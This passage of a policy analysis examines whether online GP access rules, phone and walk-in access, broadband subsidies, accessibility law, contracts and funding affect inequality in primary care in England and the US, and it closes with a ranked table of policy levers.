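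The national totals show no clear break when the rule took effect, though it must have mattered at practices that used to close their forms by mid-morning. Pulse's *GP online requests up by over one fifth in first month* reports that patients sent 8.3 million online requests in October 2025, the rule's first month, 21 per cent more than in September. But Steve Taylor of the Doctors' Association told Pulse that appointments rose from 32 million to 39 million over the same month, or about 22 per cent. October is always busy, partly because practices are giving flu vaccinations. Online requests had also been growing just as fast before the rule. They rose by 68 per cent in the year to October, and by about 76 per cent in the year to July, from 3.4 million to almost 6 million, according to the UK government's *Online GP appointment requests available everywhere from today*. By December, monthly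 requests had fallen to nearly 7.4 million.

It did not bring equal use either. *Online Consultations in English General Practice*, an analysis of NHS data, found that the average rate of requests rose from 62 to 135 a month per 1,000 patients between August 2024 and February 2026. Practices in the most deprived fifth of areas still had about 20 per cent fewer requests per patient than those in the least deprived. Vestesson and colleagues cited an estimate that deprived practices also handle roughly 10 per cent more need. Adjusted for that, they received about 27 per cent fewer online requests for the same amount of need (0.8 / 1.1 = 0.73).

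Practice size may explain part of that gap. The largest practices had five times as many requests per patient as the smallest, and small practices may have little use for an online form when the receptionist knows everyone. Only nine practices with fewer than 4,000 patients had at least 300 requests a month per 1,000 patients, which suggests that nearly all their requests go through the form. Yet five of the nine were in the most deprived fifth, and some had reached that rate only after the rule took effect. Nobody has studied whether their patients found care easier or harder to get.

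The best study of whether online access is unfair predates the rule. *Digitalization of Access to Primary Care* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2025) followed 289 practices in north-west London from January 2018 to June 2021. Practices installed their online systems at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at practices that had just installed one with changes at those that had not. Online access did not noticeably shift face-to-face, telephone and other live consultations towards younger or richer patients. Contact between patients and practices increased, and non-urgent visits to emergency departments fell slightly or stayed the same.

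This is reassuring, because the main fear was that people filling in forms would take appointments from frequent, sicker and poorer patients. But most of the extra contact came through text messages from practices, and the researchers had no data on which patients got them. If the messages went mainly to younger and richer patients, the study would have missed it. The study also covers a time when few people used the forms. The researchers counted an online route as functioning once a practice received 22 requests a month per 1,000 patients, about a sixth of the national average in February 2026.

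GPs say that the busier system leaves them time for fewer appointments. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, surveyed 1,300 practices, and 42 per cent said they were having to cut face-to-face appointments, according to The Independent. Such cuts would hurt deprived areas most, because their patients are more likely to need an examination. But the union was in a formal dispute with the government over the rule, and only about a fifth of practices took part in the survey. Pulse's more modest estimate is that the changes take up the time of more than 200,000 appointments a week, about 2 per cent of the number in October.

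Patients can also get different treatment even when every route to care stays open. *Choreographing Triage*, an observational study of several practices, describes one that kept its phone line and front desk alongside online forms. As demand rose, patients who used the forms got quicker and more continuous care than those who phoned or walked in. The practices in the study were well staffed and good with technology, so a struggling one would probably do worse. A rule on opening hours cannot prevent this on its own. Practices would also need to put all requests into one queue, ordered by urgency, and publish waiting times for each route.

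### Keeping the telephone and the front desk

English GP practices have had to let patients phone or walk in throughout the day since 2004. The contract now lists this duty beside the duty to offer online access, according to Pulse's *GP contract changed to require premises and phones remain open*. Under the 2026/27 contract, practices also must not tell patients to call back another day, and they must display opening times for phone, walk-in and online access, according to the BMA's *GP contract changes England 2026/27* (2026). The rule against telling patients to call back should most help people who rely on the phone, because patients who cannot keep ringing at 8am are the most likely to give up.

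The evidence for keeping phone and walk-in access is fairly good. Patients who phoned or walked in did not seem worse off at the digital-first practices that the Health Foundation studied, and the London practices added online access without dropping the older routes. Keeping these routes open mostly takes staff time. Brian McGregor, a GP leader in Yorkshire, warned that practices often contract out the first and last half hour of the day and may have to stop closing for lunch or training.

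The guarantee is weaker for messages the NHS sends. According to South Yorkshire ICB's *Patients receive reminders and test results*, over three years messages will go through the app first, then by text, with letters as a last resort. About a quarter of NHS App accounts are idle, so a hospital could send a reminder to one of them and consider the patient informed. The safe approach is to send a text or letter whenever an app message goes unread.

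Payment rules affect telephone care from clinicians more in the United States than in England, where practices get most of their money per registered patient and lose no money by phoning. American clinics usually bill for each visit, so many would stop making calls if insurers stopped paying for them. Older and less educated patients would lose the most because they rely most on calls. Since 2025, Medicare has allowed clinicians to bill for a telephone visit with a patient at home who cannot or does not want to use video. But for most conditions other than mental illness, Medicare's coverage of remote visits at home still depends on temporary laws that Congress has to keep renewing.

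Australia cut payment for phone consultations, a change that some people argue would push patients towards video, which is often better. Video's share of remote GP care still fell afterwards.

### Help with broadband and devices

The United States ran the largest recent test of subsidizing people's internet connections. From the end of 2021, the Affordable Connectivity Program took up to $30 a month off the bills of low-income households, or $75 on tribal lands, and about 23 million households enrolled. The program stopped taking new households in February 2024 and ended on 1 June, when its money ran out.

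In a survey by the Federal Communications Commission, which ran the program, 77 per cent of enrolled households had said that losing the benefit would make them change their plan or drop their service. Charter, a large cable company, lost internet customers in the months after the subsidy ended and mainly blamed its end for the losses. But people are poor at predicting what they will do when a bill goes up, and many households must have found the extra money by cutting back on something else.

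A $30 monthly internet subsidy for 23 million households cost about $8.3 billion a year. Much of that went to people who already had a connection, so the cost per newly connected household was far more than $360 a year. Getting people online also doesn't ensure that they will use a health app. In London, Healthwatch Kingston's *NHS App and Independent Feedback Report* found that the most common reason for not using the app was a preference for the phone or a face-to-face visit, followed by technical barriers. Fifteen per cent of everyone surveyed had never heard of the app.

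Broadband subsidies can be worthwhile for work and school, but a cheaper way to get people using a health assistant would be for a health service to pay phone companies not to charge for the data its assistant uses. Text conversations use very little data.

### Access law, contracts and published figures

Accessibility laws make it illegal to exclude disabled people, so their access does not depend on a developer's goodwill. In the UK, regulations from 2018 require public bodies to make their websites and apps accessible, and the Equality Act requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people. In the United States, a 2024 rule sets a technical standard for the websites and apps of organisations that receive federal health funding. These laws work well for technical faults such as unlabelled buttons, but they do much less for people with dementia. A general chatbot from a private company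 may also fall outside the rules for public bodies.

Health services can set their own conditions when they buy software, and they have more power to do so than a single patient or practice. About 49 per cent of English practices get their online consultation system from one company, Accurx, so one contract could change what nearly half of them offer. The NHS could require suppliers to test an assistant in several languages, publish the number of emergencies missed in each patient group and keep a version that works with a screen reader. NICE took a step in this direction by allowing the referral chatbots for talking therapy on condition that services gather more evidence. But because Accurx dominates the market, the NHS would find it hard to walk away if the company refused.

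Software suppliers' contracts should require them to provide data on online consultations. The 2026/27 contract makes practices responsible for handing over this data, but that achieves little if their software cannot produce it. When the online rule began, some suppliers could not yet provide any figures.

NHS England already publishes figures for individual practices in *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, January 2026* (2026), which is how outsiders could calculate the 20 per cent gap. These figures don't show which patients sent the requests or what happened next. Aminu and colleagues have already used OpenSAFELY to break down remote care by age, ethnicity and deprivation, so privacy need not prevent this kind of analysis. The lack of evidence on outcomes is a bigger problem. *AI Triage in Primary Care* cites a systematic review which found it still uncertain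 how unequal use of remote consultations affects patients' health.

NHS England could publish the stage-by-stage figures for My NHS GP that a good pilot would collect, broken down by group. Language is the hardest category to measure, because someone who cannot use the English version may never appear in the data. Comparing users with everyone registered at the practice would show who is missing.

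### Doctors or digital help?

Paying to get patients in poor districts onto an app may be hard to justify when GP appointments there are already scarce. The average payment per patient, weighted for expected workload, was £166.37 in the most deprived fifth of practices in 2022/23 and £182.60 in the least deprived, according to NHS-R Community's *Structural inequalities in General Practice in England*. Some of that gap arises because practices that dispense medicines receive more money. The number of fully qualified GPs per 100,000 patients ranged from 34 to 54 across England's health regions in March 2025, according to *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2024/25* by the care regulator, CQC.

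Closing the payment gap would not be very expensive. The most deprived fifth of practices have roughly 12.5 million weighted patients, so an extra £16.23 for each would cost about £200 million a year. That is about 1.5 per cent of the £13.9 billion GP contract, and less than the £240 million or more that England has spent on rolling out digital triage. There is also some reason to think it would help, because during the 2000s the NHS gave deprived areas a growing share of its budget, and the gap narrowed between rich and poor areas in deaths that medical care can prevent, although other policies may explain part of the improvement.

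The UK government announced a review of the GP funding formula in October 2025, noting that some of the formula's data was about 25 years old (*Patients in poorer areas to get better access to GPs*, 2025). The BMA's list of changes for 2026/27 does not include a new formula.

However, money does not guarantee doctors. Tudor Hart complained that doctors with a choice went elsewhere, and a new GP takes about ten years to train. Digital help is also much cheaper. If it took £10 of staff time to sign up each of the 4.27 million people whom Zhang's team linked to the deprivation gap in the NHS App, the one-off cost would be about £43 million.

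The argument for doctors is strong against another large digital programme but weak against a receptionist helping someone to log in. If a government could afford only one, extra funding for practices in poor areas would be the better choice, because those practices also serve people who will never go online and most advice from an assistant eventually leads to a clinician.

### Could strict rules take away a free tool?

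Poorer Americans are much more likely than richer ones to use a chatbot because they cannot afford a doctor, so they would lose the most if strict rules led companies to stop answering health questions. Requiring assistants to answer every health question with advice to see a doctor would have almost the same effect.

A partial withdrawal seems more likely than a complete one. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT health product, it excluded the UK and most of Europe, where health data laws are strict, but people there could still ask the ordinary ChatGPT health questions. If those laws were the reason, they kept Europeans from using a version that could read their medical records. That version would have helped people with long medical histories most.

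Weak rules also do the most harm to people without a doctor, because they have nobody to catch an assistant's mistakes. Whether a strict rule helps them depends on whether the company improves its product or withdraws it. Suppose 100 people have an emergency and no doctor to ask, and 50 would go to hospital unaided, while 70 would go with an assistant's help. A regulator then sets a standard that would raise the number to 90. If the company meets the standard, 20 more people go to hospital, and if it withdraws the product, 20 fewer do. With these invented numbers, the rule is worth having if the company is more likely to improve the product than to withdraw it.

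A free public assistant would make stricter rules less risky, because people could still use it if a company withdrew its own. This is a reason for governments to provide one before they tighten the rules. Regulators can also make companies less likely to withdraw by giving them a deadline for fixing a fault, or by letting patients use a tool while researchers gather evidence, as NICE did.

The British public leans towards caution on AI in health care. In the Health Foundation's survey, 71 per cent thought strict rules were more important than encouraging companies to develop it in the UK, and 72 per cent thought strong evidence mattered more than quick availability. The poorest group was the only one in which more people expected AI to make care worse (28 per cent) than better (22 per cent). But these people can see a GP for free, and uninsured Americans might answer differently.

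### Ranking the levers

The table ranks the policies by how strong the evidence is that they narrow a gap or stop it from widening. None of that evidence comes from a trial that compared the health of richer and poorer people.

| Rank | Policy | Best evidence | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeping telephone and walk-in access | London practices added online access beside these routes without widening gaps in live consultations | Staff for phones and front desks | Compulsory for English GP practices |
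| 2 | Paying for telephone care | Older and less educated people rely on calls, and Australia's cut did not move patients to video | Clinicians' time | Partly temporary in US Medicare |
| 3 | A free public assistant | Free online access increased contact with practices, but the AI version has had one small pilot | Part of a £10 billion programme | Due for all NHS App users by April 2028 |
| 4 | Broadband subsidies | Millions of households enrolled, but other barriers to using digital health services remained | About $8 billion a year in the US | US program ended in June 2024 |
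| 5 | Publishing use and outcomes by group | Practice figures revealed a gap in England, but nobody has shown that publication narrows it | Low | By practice in England, without outcomes |
| 6 | Conditions in public contracts | NICE has set a precedent, with no results yet | Low, unless suppliers raise prices | Case by case |
| 7 | Disability access law | The faults are well known, but the effect on care is unmeasured | Low if developers plan for it | In force for UK public bodies |

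The order would be different if it took cost into account. The last three policies are cheap enough to adopt on weak evidence. Publishing figures by group should come first, because without them a government could spend £10 billion on digital health and never find out who benefited.
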